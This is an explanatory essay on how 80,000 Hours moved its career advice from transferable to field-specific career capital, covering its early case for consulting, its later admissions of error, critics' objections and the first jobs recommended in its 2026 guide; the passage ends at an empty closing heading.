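# How 80,000 Hours moved from transferable to field-specific career capital

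## What career capital is, and the original case for keeping it transferable

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers. Benjamin Todd and William MacAskill founded it in Oxford in 2011 and named it after the number of hours in a working life of 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years. It is part of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. According to the encyclopedia entry *80,000 Hours*, it announced in March 2025 that it would focus more on artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people at most intellectual work.

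Much of 80,000 Hours' advice to young readers has been based on "career capital", a term Todd took from the writer Cal Newport. Todd (2017), in *80,000 Hours*, the book edition of the organisation's career guide, defined it as the skills, connections and credentials that put a person in a better position to make a difference later. Skills include knowledge and personality traits as well as abilities such as negotiation or data analysis. Credentials are anything that signals ability to a future employer or collaborator, so a programmer's public code counts, as does a law degree. Todd also counted savings, which he called "runway" and measured by how many months a person could live comfortably without an income. He advised at least six months, and 12 to 18 for someone who might want to make a major career change. Todd's earlier framework, from July 2013, listed only network, skills and "CV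 points", while the guide's 2023 rewrite, 80,000 Hours' *Which jobs put you in the best long-term position?*, adds character, meaning traits such as honesty and good judgement.

Some career capital is useful almost anywhere. Todd's example was learning marketing or management, because almost all organisations need those skills. Other career capital is useful mainly in one area, and his example was becoming an expert on Kenyan microfinance. 80,000 Hours has called the first kind both "flexible" and "transferable", which mean the same thing. "Narrow", "specialist" and "field-specific" all refer to the second kind. The difference is one of degree. For instance, in the 2023 rewrite, 80,000 Hours gives information security as an example of specialist capital but also recommends it as a skill with good backup options.

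From about 2014 to 2017, 80,000 Hours told young readers to lean towards transferable career capital, an emphasis it later called a mistake. Its topic archive shows that the guide's chapter on the subject first went online in October 2014. The book followed in 2016.

### Why invest early, and why transferably

Todd's case starts with the age at which people do their best work. Incomes usually peak in the 40s, which he took as a sign that most people need about 20 years to reach peak productivity. Experts tend to do their best work between 30 and 60: around 30 in pure mathematics and theoretical physics, around 40 in psychology and chemistry, and around 50 in history, philosophy and medicine. The average chief executive of an S&P 500 company is 55, and so is the average first-term US president. Todd also drew on the psychologist K. Anders Ericsson, whose field of research found that expert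 performance in established fields takes 10 to 30 years of focused practice. A new graduate is a long way from her peak, and whatever raises her abilities at 23 remains useful for four decades. So if a first job offers either impact or career capital but not both, she should lean towards career capital.

The ages of chief executives and presidents are among the weaker figures. Boards and voters promote people with long records, so these ages are poor evidence of when those people would have done the job best. But the argument holds even if the curve is only roughly right, and it's hard to dispute that most 22-year-olds have their most useful years ahead of them.

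The curve doesn't favour transferable capital. If mastery takes 10 to 30 years of practice in one field, that is, if anything, a reason to choose the field early. Todd based the rest of his case for transferable capital on uncertainty.

Todd wanted readers to keep their career capital transferable partly because it is hard to predict how the world will change. He pointed out that jobs such as data scientist hadn't existed ten years earlier, and he cited a 2013 estimate that about half of all jobs were at high risk of automation within twenty years. He also collected cases of experts misjudging machines. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom predicted that computers would take ten years to beat the best human players of the board game Go, but Google DeepMind's program did it in March 2016. The most pressing problems change too. In the 1960s the big issue was nuclear war, and hardly anyone had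 heard of climate change. Todd expected global health to become less pressing within twenty years and new problems to emerge, and he wanted readers to be able to switch to them.

Todd's general point has held up better than his forecasts. He thought the safest jobs were those that needed creativity, high-level problem-solving and social intelligence, but by the 2023 rewrite, 80,000 Hours was pointing out that generating ideas had become a strength of the latest AI systems. A skill that every employer wants today can also lose its value to all of them at once.

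People are also uncertain about themselves. Todd cited a 2013 study by Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, who found that people's interests change more than they expect. Someone who hasn't yet tried any jobs also can't easily know which would suit her. Todd's cautionary cases included Topher, who left a philosophy PhD when he saw little chance of an academic post he wanted and then had to retrain, and Tara, a Red Cross pharmacist who decided she could do more good elsewhere, where her specialised knowledge was no use. Todd had already argued in the 2013 framework that most people can't tell what projects they will be working on more than three to five years ahead. He preferred to judge a job by the general ability it builds.

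A small calculation brings out what this argument depends on. Suppose field-specific capital is worth S to someone who ends up working in the field and nothing to anyone else, while transferable capital is worth T in either case. If the chance of ending up in the field is p, then transferable capital is the better bet whenever

T > p × S.

If field-specific capital were worthless outside its field, a student with a 25% chance of ending up in the field would need it to be worth more than four times as much as transferable capital to justify choosing it. For a student who is 80% sure, the threshold would be 1.25 times. Field-specific capital is rarely worthless elsewhere, so the real thresholds are lower. Nearly all of Todd's case is about p, and he was surely right that p is low for a typical undergraduate. He said much less about the ratio of S to T. His remark that keeping the option to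 switch problems is probably worth it "even if it slightly reduces your impact in the short run" suggests he thought keeping that option sacrificed little.

80,000 Hours' *Should I help now or later?* (2015) advised readers to wait while their views about causes were unstable. It also warned that in areas where little work has been done and which could grow fast, people who wait may find that others have already done the best work. For people early in their careers, 80,000 Hours still favoured investing first. An April 2017 update, *Should you wait to make a difference?*, told readers who were very uncertain about which problems matter most to learn transferable skills like marketing and management.

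Todd distinguished building transferable capital from refusing to rule out any options. He told readers to commit to one path, do very well in it, and take the skills elsewhere if they had to.

### Consulting, economics and code

Todd pointed the most uncertain readers towards the technology sector, management consulting, professional services firms such as the big four accountants, and small, fast-growing companies with a good boss. Consulting firms train their recruits hard and surround them with productive colleagues. Their names also look good on a CV, and people who leave them go into almost every sector. He preferred consulting to law and investment banking because it was growing, led to a wider range of later jobs and exposed junior staff to several industries. He also thought there were better arguments that parts of law and banking do harm.

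He singled out the economics PhD among graduate degrees. By his figures, more than 90% of economists could get research positions, compared with about half of people with biology PhDs, and those who left academia could go into policy or well-paid corporate work. He also recommended computer science and applied mathematics. Three-month programming bootcamps were a faster route, and he said they often placed over 90% of their students in jobs. 80,000 Hours' *Self-developer*, an undated early page, mentions many people who had raised their income by 20% to 100% within six months by learning to program.

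The weight 80,000 Hours gave to career capital is clearest in its *In which career can you make the most difference?*, a ranking of 16 careers that Todd published in February 2014. He scored each career out of 5 on career capital and on three ways of having an immediate impact: the work itself, donations and advocacy. Donations were included because of earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income. 80,000 Hours placed great emphasis on earning to give in its early years, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. Todd gave career capital three times the weight of each other factor, so it counted for as much as the other three combined.

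Tech entrepreneurship came first and consulting second. They were the only two careers that scored 5 for career capital. The last two columns below show Todd's total scores, first with his triple weight and then with all four factors weighted equally.

| Career (rank in 2014) | Career capital | Direct contribution | Donations | Advocacy | Sum, career capital tripled | Sum, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
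| Tech entrepreneurship (1) | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 26 | 16 |
| Consulting (2) | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2.5 | 23.5 | 13.5 |
| Party politics, UK (3) | 3 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 21 | 15 |
| Founding effective nonprofits (4) | 4 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 22 | 14 |
| Economics PhD (8) | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 18 | 10 |
| Software engineering (9) | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 16.5 | 10.5 |
| Work at effective socially-oriented organisations (11) | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 16 | 10 |
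| Policy-oriented civil service (14) | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 15 | 11 |

With equal weights, consulting would have dropped to a tie for fourth place, and on the three impact scores alone it would have come eleventh. Consulting therefore owed its place to the weighting, whereas tech entrepreneurship would have stayed near the top either way. These calculations are rough, because Todd called the scores informed judgement calls and warned that the numbers rank careers but don't measure the gaps between them.

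The career capital score also penalized narrowness, because it was based partly on whether a job builds transferable skills or narrower ones. Party politics lost points because the experience might count only in political and policy careers. Todd marked down journalism and grant-making at foundations for similar reasons.

### Business before charity

The advice most strongly discouraged going straight to work for a charity, a step many idealistic graduates took for granted. In 80,000 Hours' *Why you usually shouldn’t work at nonprofits straight after graduation* (2015), MacAskill argued that many social programmes don't work and that nonprofits with small budgets have little to spend on training. It is also much easier to move from a company to a charity than the other way round, so 80,000 Hours advised anyone who wanted to try both to start outside the nonprofit sector. MacAskill made an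 exception for well-run charities working on particularly important causes, especially if they offered good training.

Some readers followed this advice. 80,000 Hours profiled one, a former Peace Corps volunteer in El Salvador, who had planned to join an NGO in a poor country but went into business first to build skills.

The evidence came largely from MacAskill's interviews with leaders of five well-regarded development charities, which 80,000 Hours published as *What do leaders of effective nonprofits say about working in nonprofits?* (2015). Paul Niehaus of GiveDirectly said that almost all of its hires came directly from private-sector firms such as McKinsey. Will Snell of Development Media International had gone into nonprofits straight from university and wished he had first spent four or five years in business. Rob Mather of the Against Malaria Foundation would also start in business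 if business and nonprofits appealed to him equally, though he called this a personal view. Alan Fenwick of the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative disagreed, saying he valued a year's work at an effective charity as much as a master's degree. He had the most trouble hiring specialists, namely biostatisticians and health economists.

MacAskill warned that the sample was small and covered only international development. The guide generalized from the same interviews, stating that leaders of effective nonprofits hire from the corporate sector, though only Niehaus had clearly said that. The interviews do support the narrower claim that business experience is good preparation for running a development charity, but they are not evidence about what a research institute or a policy group needs.

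Not everyone at 80,000 Hours was sure that a prestigious employer was the better start. A staff member argued in *Working at effective altruist organisations* (November 2015) that jobs at EA organisations build better career capital than people assume. The author conceded that few employers had heard of these organisations, that the jobs led to no obvious next step and that young teams had little experience to pass on. But the author also pointed to the unusual achievements of people in the movement, such as raising $500 million in charitable pledges or getting into the startup accelerator Y Combinator. Some people who had been through McKinsey or Harvard Business School had found their contacts in the movement more valuable. The movement also seemed to be doubling in size each year, so people who joined early would quickly gain responsibility.

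The author admitted to being biased, and a list of successes leaves out people whose careers didn't benefit from such a job. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that the argument also depended on the movement continuing to grow. Still, it was a case for career capital that is worth most inside one community, published while the organisation was telling most young readers to build transferable capital.

Todd's book also included such jobs. He listed GiveWell, which evaluates charities, among the good first employers, and the last of his four routes to career capital was to do work that contributes. He wrote that for people with a clearer idea of their long-term aims "there's probably something better than consulting", but this was in the middle of a passage recommending consulting, and the chapter's summary lists the top consultancies and technology firms again without that qualification.

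## What 80,000 Hours said it got wrong, and why it changed its view

In 2017, 80,000 Hours narrowed its work, replacing workshops with one-on-one coaching. It wanted to get its most committed readers into "priority paths", its term for the roles it most wants people to fill within its priority problem areas. Its examples in 2018 included AI policy, AI safety research and operations management at top organisations. People heading for these jobs needed different preparation from typical undergraduates, but both groups were reading the same career guide.

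### The December 2017 admission

80,000 Hours' *Annual review December 2017* (2017) lists career capital first among the year's challenges. The full entry, headed "People misunderstand our views on career capital", also appears in *Our mistakes*, a public list of errors that the organisation compiled from its reviews. Some engaged readers were concentrating on consulting, software engineering and tech entrepreneurship, which 80,000 Hours thought were rarely the best early options for someone focused on its top problems. It said most such people should try to enter a priority path directly or perhaps go to graduate school.

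80,000 Hours argued that field-specific career capital is usually more useful than transferable capital for someone who has settled on a problem to work on. Consulting builds transferable capital, so it is the best option only for people who are very uncertain what to aim for.

Jobs with high immediate impact also build career capital, especially the field-specific kind. If most of the jobs 80,000 Hours recommends offer both, readers will rarely need Todd's rule of putting career capital before impact.

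The remaining reason was urgency. A discount rate on talent measures how much less a year of someone's work is worth to a field for each year it is delayed. A young field might have a high rate because early researchers shape its direction and train the people who follow. 80,000 Hours said these rates were quite high in some priority paths and seemed to have risen, which made career capital less valuable.

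If work lost 20% of its value with each year of delay, a rate invented for illustration, work done two years from now would be worth 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of what it would be worth today. Two years of training would then have to raise a person's later impact by about 56% to break even, since 1 ÷ 0.64 is about 1.56. At a rate of 5%, the training would have to add only about 11%. Both figures assume that the person achieves nothing during the training and would have learned nothing in a job. If the job would have taught them something too, the training would have to add more.

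The same arithmetic counts against field-specific training. At 20% a year, a five-year PhD with no useful output along the way would have to triple a person's later impact to make up for the delay. Yet graduate school was one of the routes 80,000 Hours preferred to consulting. By the end of 2017 it counted more than 15 graduate students who were aiming for technical AI safety research because of its advice. PhD students do produce research during their training, and one of this group had already published an AI safety paper. But urgency is a reason to avoid long preparation of any kind, so it doesn't favour field-specific capital over transferable capital.

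80,000 Hours took a good part of the blame for readers misunderstanding its views on career capital. It said it had put too much emphasis on flexibility and not enough on the career capital needed in its most pressing problem areas. It also blamed its career ranking, which it had since changed, and its career quiz, which still rated consulting and tech entrepreneurship highly. Readers had previously misunderstood its views on earning to give too, and 80,000 Hours thought some misunderstanding was unavoidable when spreading complex ideas to a mass audience. It planned to publish a clarifying article in January 2018 and rewrite the guide's main chapter later that year.

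### A year with the old advice still up

In late 2018, a critic on the EA Forum wrote that a newcomer who opened the career guide from 80,000 Hours' front page would still find the old case for transferable skills, while the newer advice was in an annual report she was unlikely to open. The critic did not object to 80,000 Hours changing its mind, but thought it should have changed or removed the old page instead of blaming readers for misunderstanding it. The critic also found that the 80,000 Hours quiz recommended the British civil service whatever answers they gave, without asking whether they were British.

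The critic also found 80,000 Hours vague about what it takes to get particular jobs, and knew many people who came away from the site demoralised. Another complaint was that the site had almost no concrete advice on backup plans, which most people who aim for very competitive jobs will end up needing. Transferable career capital is a kind of backup plan, so an organisation that tells people to specialise has more need to explain what they should do if they fail.

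The critic overstated the contradiction by saying the new advice was to focus exclusively on field-specific capital. 80,000 Hours had said only that such capital is usually more useful to people focused on its top problems. But the main criticism was fair, and 80,000 Hours apologised and put a note at the top of the old chapter.

80,000 Hours then included an entry in its 2018 review titled "We still haven't updated our writing on career capital". It agreed there that the old article had misrepresented its views and said it should have added the note a year earlier. It had drafted two major articles on the subject but published neither, because Todd was short of writing time. The site had hundreds of pages of old content, and the equivalent of only about one full-time employee worked on written content, with another on the podcast. 80,000 Hours also put a disclaimer on the quiz, and had taken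 the quiz down by 2020. It planned to have a warning appear automatically on old articles unless staff switched it off.

The staff shortage is a good explanation for the missing articles, but not for the missing note, which needed only a few sentences. The delay probably kept affecting readers for some time. 80,000 Hours estimated that people took about two years on average between first using the site and reporting a major career change, so someone who read the unmarked chapter in mid-2018 might have acted on it in 2020.

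### What had changed by 2019

80,000 Hours gave its fullest explanation in November 2019, in Todd's article *Before committing to management consulting, consider directly entering priority paths, policy, startups*. Todd wrote in an appendix that the organisation had "likely erred" by highlighting the memorable idea that working in consulting could do more good than working at a nonprofit. It hadn't appreciated how hard that idea would be to shift or how much readers would simplify it. It had tried to clarify its views as early as 2015, but its advisers kept meeting people who overvalued prestigious corporate jobs. Some already had PhDs from top programmes in relevant areas and still thought they needed to spend time in consulting.

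Todd still believed that prestigious corporate jobs often build more career capital than typical nonprofit jobs. But he argued that a job at a top organisation working directly on a pressing problem can be better than either, and supported this with a detailed comparison. He also listed five ways 80,000 Hours' views had changed since 2015.

One reason was that 80,000 Hours' priority paths had shifted towards policy and research jobs in niche areas, and corporate work is not the best way into those. This may be the simplest of the five explanations. MacAskill's interviewees ran development charities, which can use a good general manager, whereas a group studying AI policy is more likely to want someone who knows AI policy.

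80,000 Hours had also lowered its opinion of earning to give. Consulting pays well and leads to other well-paid jobs, but this matters less for someone who doesn't plan to donate most of the money.

Todd gave several reasons why flexibility itself now seemed less valuable. The organisation had become more confident about which problems were most pressing. It had realised that other routes, such as an economics degree, also have good backup options. Keeping the option of earning to give open seemed less useful. Specialisation is also more useful to someone who works with a community, presumably because other members can cover the skills she lacks.

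Greater confidence about which problems should come first makes it more likely that a person will use her field-specific capital, and good backup options mean that it keeps some value if she doesn't. But a student who doesn't share 80,000 Hours' confidence that AI or pandemics should come first is as uncertain as she was before, so most of Todd's earlier argument for transferable capital still applies to her.

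Over seven years, 80,000 Hours had also watched people take prestigious corporate jobs and then return to work aimed directly at important problems. Most didn't seem to have gained obviously more useful skills, or to have reached senior positions sooner, than people who had focused on impact throughout. Todd didn't think they were clearly worse off either, and noted that there were fewer alternatives when they started.

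This evidence is informal, though the 2014 ranking had nothing like it. The comparison leaves out people who went into corporate work and never came back, which probably makes the corporate route look better than it was. On the other hand, those who went straight into high-impact work may already have been unusually able or well connected. Individual cases can't settle which route is better. Among its successes for 2018, 80,000 Hours described Habiba Islam, who had trained as a barrister and worked as a consultant at PwC before becoming senior administrator for two Oxford research institutes. She cleared obstacles to their hiring, finances and office move. Her years at PwC may well have helped, but there is no way to know how she would have done without them.

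The last change concerned exploration. A first job is partly a test of what suits a person, and 80,000 Hours had come to think that the paths most worth testing are those that could have the highest impact in the long term. For most people it advised, consulting wasn't one of those paths. Two years in consulting would show them whether they were good at it, which isn't very useful to know if they never meant to stay.

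The list doesn't include urgency. Todd wrote that 80,000 Hours had been more focused on urgency several years earlier, which had also made it less keen on consulting, but that it had since become more unsure. In the 2018 review, 80,000 Hours had already said it should have been more sceptical of its talent survey, especially about discount rates and the value of recent hires. For instance, it had given too little thought to how much senior staff time new recruits can take up. It didn't think this changed its core advice, which makes sense. Although a lower discount rate makes training more worthwhile, it still matters whether the training is relevant to the job.

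### Misreading, poor presentation or a change of mind

80,000 Hours first described the problem as a misunderstanding, and for some readers it was. In *Benjamin Todd on the key ideas of 80,000 Hours* (Wiblin, Harris and Todd, 2020), an episode of the organisation's podcast recorded in November 2019, Todd said that career capital was the misunderstanding most on his mind. He described people who could have gone straight to a top think tank to work on AI policy but wondered whether to join PwC first. They had misread the guide, or at least missed its qualifications. Besides its advice for uncertain readers, the book edition (80,000 Hours, 2017) listed first steps, such as think tank research and working for a politician, for people interested in a certain area. It also said that an especially urgent opportunity could justify putting impact before career capital, even early on.

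But most young readers don't have an offer from a think tank. They are uncertain, and the guide told uncertain people to consider consulting. The chapter also named "Not building flexible career capital" as one of two common mistakes it would help them avoid, so readers were right to take flexible career capital as the main message.

The presentation was also at fault, and remained so after the 2018 apology. 80,000 Hours (2023) still had that heading on the contents page of the book's February 2023 edition, more than five years after the organisation first admitted the problem. A newer version of the guide instead lists other common mistakes, including waiting too long to have an impact.

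Each successive document gives more evidence that 80,000 Hours changed its mind. As early as 2017, it said that discount rates seemed to have risen, which its existing guide didn't mention. In 2018 it said it had failed to communicate how its views had changed, and in 2019 it listed the changes. The EA Forum's topic page on career capital also describes a change in advice, saying that 80,000 Hours "used to recommend" flexible capital to people who were uncertain about their careers.

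The word "misunderstanding" therefore fits readers who already had a clear plan, but not the larger number who did roughly what the guide suggested. In 2018 the main failure was in presentation, because 80,000 Hours knew its view had changed but didn't mark the old page as outdated. By 2019 most of the difference between the old advice and the new came from 80,000 Hours changing its mind.

Todd's own career suggests that the idea of career capital could mislead a careful reader. As Wiblin and colleagues discussed, Todd once chose between a job in finance and running 80,000 Hours, before he had thought of career capital. He believed that running 80,000 Hours had given him more of it than finance would have, but he suspected that knowing about the concept then would have pushed him towards finance.

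## The case for field-specific capital, and the first jobs now recommended

In his original case for transferable capital, Todd said little about how much more field-specific capital is worth to people who do enter the field. 80,000 Hours focused on this in its November 2019 article on consulting. It reasoned that career capital is valuable because of the roles it opens later, and that the highest-impact roles usually need specialised knowledge and skills, which consulting rarely provides. Consulting is therefore seldom the best way into a priority path, even if it is a good job to have had.

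Todd wrote for readers who could get an offer from a top firm and who shared the organisation's longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Many of the people 80,000 Hours advised stopped looking once they had such an offer. Todd thought most of them could find something better, though he still considered consulting good for career capital, especially for practical "do-er" types.

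### Consulting and a good nonprofit, factor by factor

To support this, 80,000 Hours compared strategy consulting with a job at a good nonprofit in a top problem area. It chose consulting as the strongest of the prestigious corporate jobs, and the nonprofit because people often consider nonprofit work the early step in a priority path that builds the least career capital. If the nonprofit does well, graduate school or a job at an AI company should do better.

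Todd did not think consulting was clearly better for making connections. Consulting firms hire impressive people, and their former staff work in many industries, but a junior consultant mostly meets other consultants and clients in sectors such as finance or manufacturing. At the nonprofit, she would meet people who know the problem, may work with her later and can mentor her. Todd thought mentors were especially important in fields where a newcomer can do damage by accident.

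The consultants Todd knew had learned about IT systems at Japanese banks, mergers and acquisitions law, and sewage companies. Knowledge of biotechnology or AI policy would have been more useful to them, although people who come from another industry know things their new colleagues don't.

Consulting does better on skills. It teaches communication, problem-solving, some kinds of research and general professionalism. Management consulting teaches less management than its name suggests, because consultants rarely manage anyone for some years, while junior nonprofit staff often manage volunteers or freelancers. But consultancies spend far more on training than nonprofits do. They also teach operations, but mainly how to improve the systems of large organisations. Most of the organisations 80,000 Hours recommended were academic institutes or nonprofits with fewer than 50 employees, which needed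 people to set up systems and run them.

Consulting clearly has the advantage for savings. 80,000 Hours' *Management consulting (for skill-building & earning to give)*, an older career review, puts graduates' starting pay at $60,000 to $105,000. But new consultants often save less than they hoped because their colleagues spend a lot.

A job at McKinsey signals intelligence, competence and conscientiousness, but 80,000 Hours pointed out that anyone who can get the job can probably show these qualities already, for instance through good grades. Employers in its priority areas are often more impressed by relevant skills and evident motivation, and in academia a corporate job can count slightly against a candidate.

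The last factor is personal fit. People achieve most in work that suits them, and Todd expected many of his readers to find an important problem more motivating than corporate work. He also thought it easier to do something impressive in a neglected area than on a crowded, structured path. The nonprofit is riskier, though, because someone who achieves little there leaves without a well-known employer on their CV.

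Todd concluded that consulting is clearly better only for savings, and that the other factors either favour the nonprofit or could favour either job. His argument is convincing mainly for readers who have already chosen a problem. 80,000 Hours is itself a small nonprofit in this field, so it was judging jobs much like its own. An organisation with fewer than 50 employees also can't hire many graduates each year.

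Some people in the field were harsher. In *Anonymous answers*, 80,000 Hours' collection of interviews with people whose work it respects, one interviewee said consulting "makes you a worse thinker" and leaves people focused on style over substance. Another comment was that people who arrive from the private sector are "basically starting fresh". But the collection also includes advice to spend the early years gaining skills, options and self-knowledge, because the most successful people the speaker knew had often needed 5 to 20 years before they could do much that was useful. 80,000 Hours stressed that these were not its own views.

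### Two estimates and a few careers

80,000 Hours estimated that someone with an offer from a top consulting firm would have at least a 65% chance of finding something better if they searched widely. It also guessed that consulting is the best option for perhaps 10% of the people who might get such jobs. Both figures are judgements, not based on data. Together, they imply that up to a quarter of these people have a better option but wouldn't find it even if they searched widely.

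Todd's 65% estimate applies only to people with an offer from a top firm, and by 80,000 Hours' figures these firms accept around 1% to 3% of applicants. Todd acknowledged that the average job in most of the categories he recommended would usually be no better than an offer from one of the top three firms. He assumed that people with such an offer could get the best entry-level jobs elsewhere, so his estimate is little reassurance to a graduate whom McKinsey turns down.

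The supporting evidence was informal observation that corporate jobs had not clearly helped former advisees. Some who had focused on impact throughout their careers had raised millions of dollars for charity, founded new fields or attended Y Combinator, but they might have done just as well if they had first spent two years at a bank.

One case was Lewis Bollard, a program officer at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, who had spent a year at the consultancy Bain. He told 80,000 Hours that he had taken the job as "a sort of a cop out" because he wasn't ready to work full-time on animal advocacy. He thought he had gained few useful skills and had mainly learned about particular business sectors. But he thought consulting could suit people who want to manage nonprofits or give money away. Bollard stayed only a year, and Todd thought consulting was more useful than usual in Bollard's field because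 it can lead into the meat-alternatives industry.

The other case was Todd's own choice of 80,000 Hours over finance. He had met people he expected to work with again and learned how to run an organisation with a social mission. But he was a founder, and few graduates can choose between working in finance and running their own nonprofit.

### What to do instead, and when to accept

80,000 Hours recommended several alternatives:

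- research assistant jobs at top think tanks, or work for a member of Congress, a campaign or the executive branch
- graduate school, above all in economics or machine learning
- top AI companies, including some non-technical roles
- promising startups
- nonprofits and research institutes in top problem areas
- learning about China
- anything that might lead to an unusually impressive achievement or a large impact within five years.

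Most of these also keep other options open. People in policy, for instance, can switch to working on a different problem. One anonymous interviewee suggested treating law or business school as the backup, since a risky job in a relevant area would strengthen the application.

Consulting still makes sense for quite a few people. 80,000 Hours thought it most useful to practical people heading for operations management or government, though both have more direct routes in. It is more attractive in Europe, where there are fewer good startup jobs and governments have less influence over emerging technologies than in the US. It also suits people who may want to earn to give. In global health, specialised knowledge and connections matter less and money is scarcer. People in the field often recommend consulting as a first step, which fits the advice MacAskill heard from leaders of development charities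 in 2015. Todd suggested that consultants in the top 10% of their cohort consider staying, and that others look for more direct work after two or three years.

### A consulting offer and an interest in AI policy

A final-year student who hopes to work on AI policy might receive an offer from a top consultancy in September. Think tanks and graduate schools usually decide between December and February, so she may have to answer the firm before hearing from them. Fellowships can make the timing harder. According to Larkin's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), these programmes run once or twice a year with short application windows, and many winter cohorts had closed by October 2026.

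If she can't hold on to the offer, a 65% chance of something better isn't enough to justify declining it. Suppose the consulting job is worth 1 to her later career, a policy job is worth V, and whatever she would fall back on is worth 0.6. If q is her chance of getting the policy job, she should decline when

q × V + (1 − q) × 0.6 > 1.

At q = 65%, the policy job has to be worth at least 1.22, or 22% more than consulting, and at 40% it has to be worth at least 1.6. These values are invented, but her chance is probably below 65%, because Todd's estimate covered a search across every kind of alternative and she is considering only one. If the think tank rejects her and she has both answers before she must decide, she loses only the time she spent applying. That is a good reason to follow Todd's advice and start looking before the final year, for example with a policy internship.

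If she does get a research job at a good think tank, she should probably take it. 80,000 Hours suggested that a year at Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI might impress future employers in AI policy more than a year in the corporate sector. Few people have more than a couple of years' experience in AI governance, according to *Which skills will be most valuable in the future?*, a chapter of 80,000 Hours' 2026 career guide. Two years in a think tank, unlike two years in consulting, could therefore make her one of the more experienced people in the field.

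In *Career capital*, another chapter of the guide, 80,000 Hours says that someone should spend two years at Deloitte before joining a nonprofit only if she will then join at a significantly more senior level. Our student could ask people working in AI policy whether former consultants start above research assistants. If they don't, she would lose two years of relevant work by consulting first.

She may not need another degree either. 80,000 Hours describes Rashida Polk, who joined the Horizon Fellowship, a programme that helps people move into technology policy, after eight years as a nurse. In under two years she was working on committee hearings about the origins of COVID-19. If no one hires the student at first, she can produce something on her own. Jeffrey Ding began translating Chinese articles about AI for a newsletter, which reached 17,000 subscribers. He is now an assistant professor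 and has testified to the US Senate. 80,000 Hours chose these examples because they worked out, so they show that such moves are possible but not how likely they are to succeed. If the student has no other offer by the time she must answer, consulting is a reasonable choice, and she can ask for projects that involve AI or government.

### First jobs in the 2026 guide

80,000 Hours published the new edition of its guide with Penguin in May 2026, after Todd spent most of a year revising it. The chapter on first jobs, *Which jobs best advance your career?*, has six categories. The 2023 edition had much the same six, and most of them were already on the 2019 list.

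| First job, in the 2026 order | Main difference from the 2023 edition |
|---|---|
| A smaller, growing, high-performing organisation | The 2023 edition recommended growing organisations with a strong reputation and weighed small against large |
| An established route into policy | Up from third place |
| Graduate school in a carefully chosen subject | Down from second place; more encouraging about master's degrees |
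| A skill that employers value and can verify, learned in 3–12 months | Programming bootcamps are no longer the first example |
| Anything where the reader might excel | Little change |
| Learning by doing good | Little change |

The biggest change is in how the guide treats large firms. In 2023, 80,000 Hours still included consulting, finance and professional services among the options people commonly consider in its first category. In 2026, it lists them after all six categories, as something else to consider. Todd doesn't dismiss them, since many people the organisation has advised learned a lot at these firms and moved on to more meaningful work.

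Todd gives two main reasons for preferring smaller organisations, and the first is promotion. Suppose a firm has one manager for every five junior employees, managers stay nine years and juniors stay three. If the firm isn't growing, a third of a management job opens up during the five juniors' three years, so each has about a 1 in 15 chance of promotion. If the firm doubles in size in that time, it needs another manager, and the existing one may also move up. 80,000 Hours puts each junior's chance at about 32% in that case. But this estimate assumes that the firm hires no managers from outside and that it does double, which is hard to predict. Todd also warns that many small organisations are dysfunctional.

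The second reason, which is new, is AI. Todd thinks standardised junior white-collar jobs are among the easiest for AI to replace, which makes the corporate track less attractive "or at least higher risk". 80,000 Hours says language models learn from internet text, which covers a lot of routine office work. In most of the research it found, the largest predicted effects are on routine tasks in white-collar jobs, especially those paying $100,000 to $200,000 in the US. 80,000 Hours finds it plausible that consultants who deal with clients and set direction will become more valuable while firms need fewer junior analysts. In software engineering, hiring of the most junior staff had shown signs of falling while senior employment rose.

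This is a forecast with some early evidence behind it. It is better read as a warning against routine junior work in any sector than as a clear argument for field-specific capital, because a think-tank research assistant who summarises documents all day does routine office work too.

Such recommendations can become outdated quickly, as the advice on programming shows. About ten years ago, 80,000 Hours told many readers to learn to code, and the number of US software developers then grew from about 1.35 million in 2015 to 2.08 million in 2024. It now calls the question of whether to learn to code "much more ambiguous". Its 2026 examples of short courses include data science, languages and AI governance.

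Todd also reports what became of a magician in the 2019 article, who had been choosing between consulting and a possible television show in India. 80,000 Hours names him as Romil Depala. He never sold the show, but he released a documentary, helped create some of the most-viewed channels on Meta and Snap, and has since helped several AI risk nonprofits gain tens of thousands of extra views. Todd adds that the less relevant a field is, the greater the success has to be.

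The advice on leading AI companies has become more cautious. In 2019, 80,000 Hours simply listed them among good alternatives to consulting. By 2023, it was advising readers to work there, ideally on safety or policy, and not to take harmful roles for the sake of career capital. In 2026, it calls working at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind "a more difficult question", because the work might speed up the risks from AI. It is keener on startups that apply existing AI to important problems.

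Yet frontier AI companies offer some of the best field-specific capital available. In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated in August 2024), 80,000 Hours rates them among the best places to build a career in AI safety, but thinks the overwhelming majority of jobs there speed up the development of dangerous systems. The career capital also has drawbacks. Colleagues may influence an employee to take the risks less seriously, and high pay can make it hard to leave. Governments and independent evaluators may distrust someone who still owns shares in the company. Until May 2024, OpenAI also used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it.

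Even so, two people in the guide's success stories joined these companies, both in the kind of role 80,000 Hours favours. Bilal Chughtai left a cosmology PhD after a week and later joined DeepMind to study how AI models work internally. According to 80,000 Hours, Daniel Ziegler spent six weeks after college studying machine learning intensively with a housemate, then joined OpenAI's safety team.

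## Where critics disagreed, and how the advice has moved since

By 2019, some people in effective altruism worried that the new advice would mislead readers in the opposite direction. That year, a critic who worked in AI safety argued on the EA Forum that most people in the movement should spend at least their first few years building career capital, mostly outside the movement's own organisations. He marked the assumptions he hadn't justified and asked for pushback, and an 80,000 Hours staff member offered some in the comments.

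The critic and the staff member disagreed less than it first seemed. The staff member took him to be fairly positive about jobs like McKinsey, but he replied that consulting was only an illustration and said he would change one mention of it to think tanks. He saw consulting and going straight from university to an EA organisation as two extremes, and was arguing against the second without defending the first. Both thought a job at a top think tank was an excellent start. But there are few such jobs and new graduates rarely get them, so the critic thought most people faced a harsher choice between broad and narrow experience than this example suggested.

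### How far to trust today's priorities

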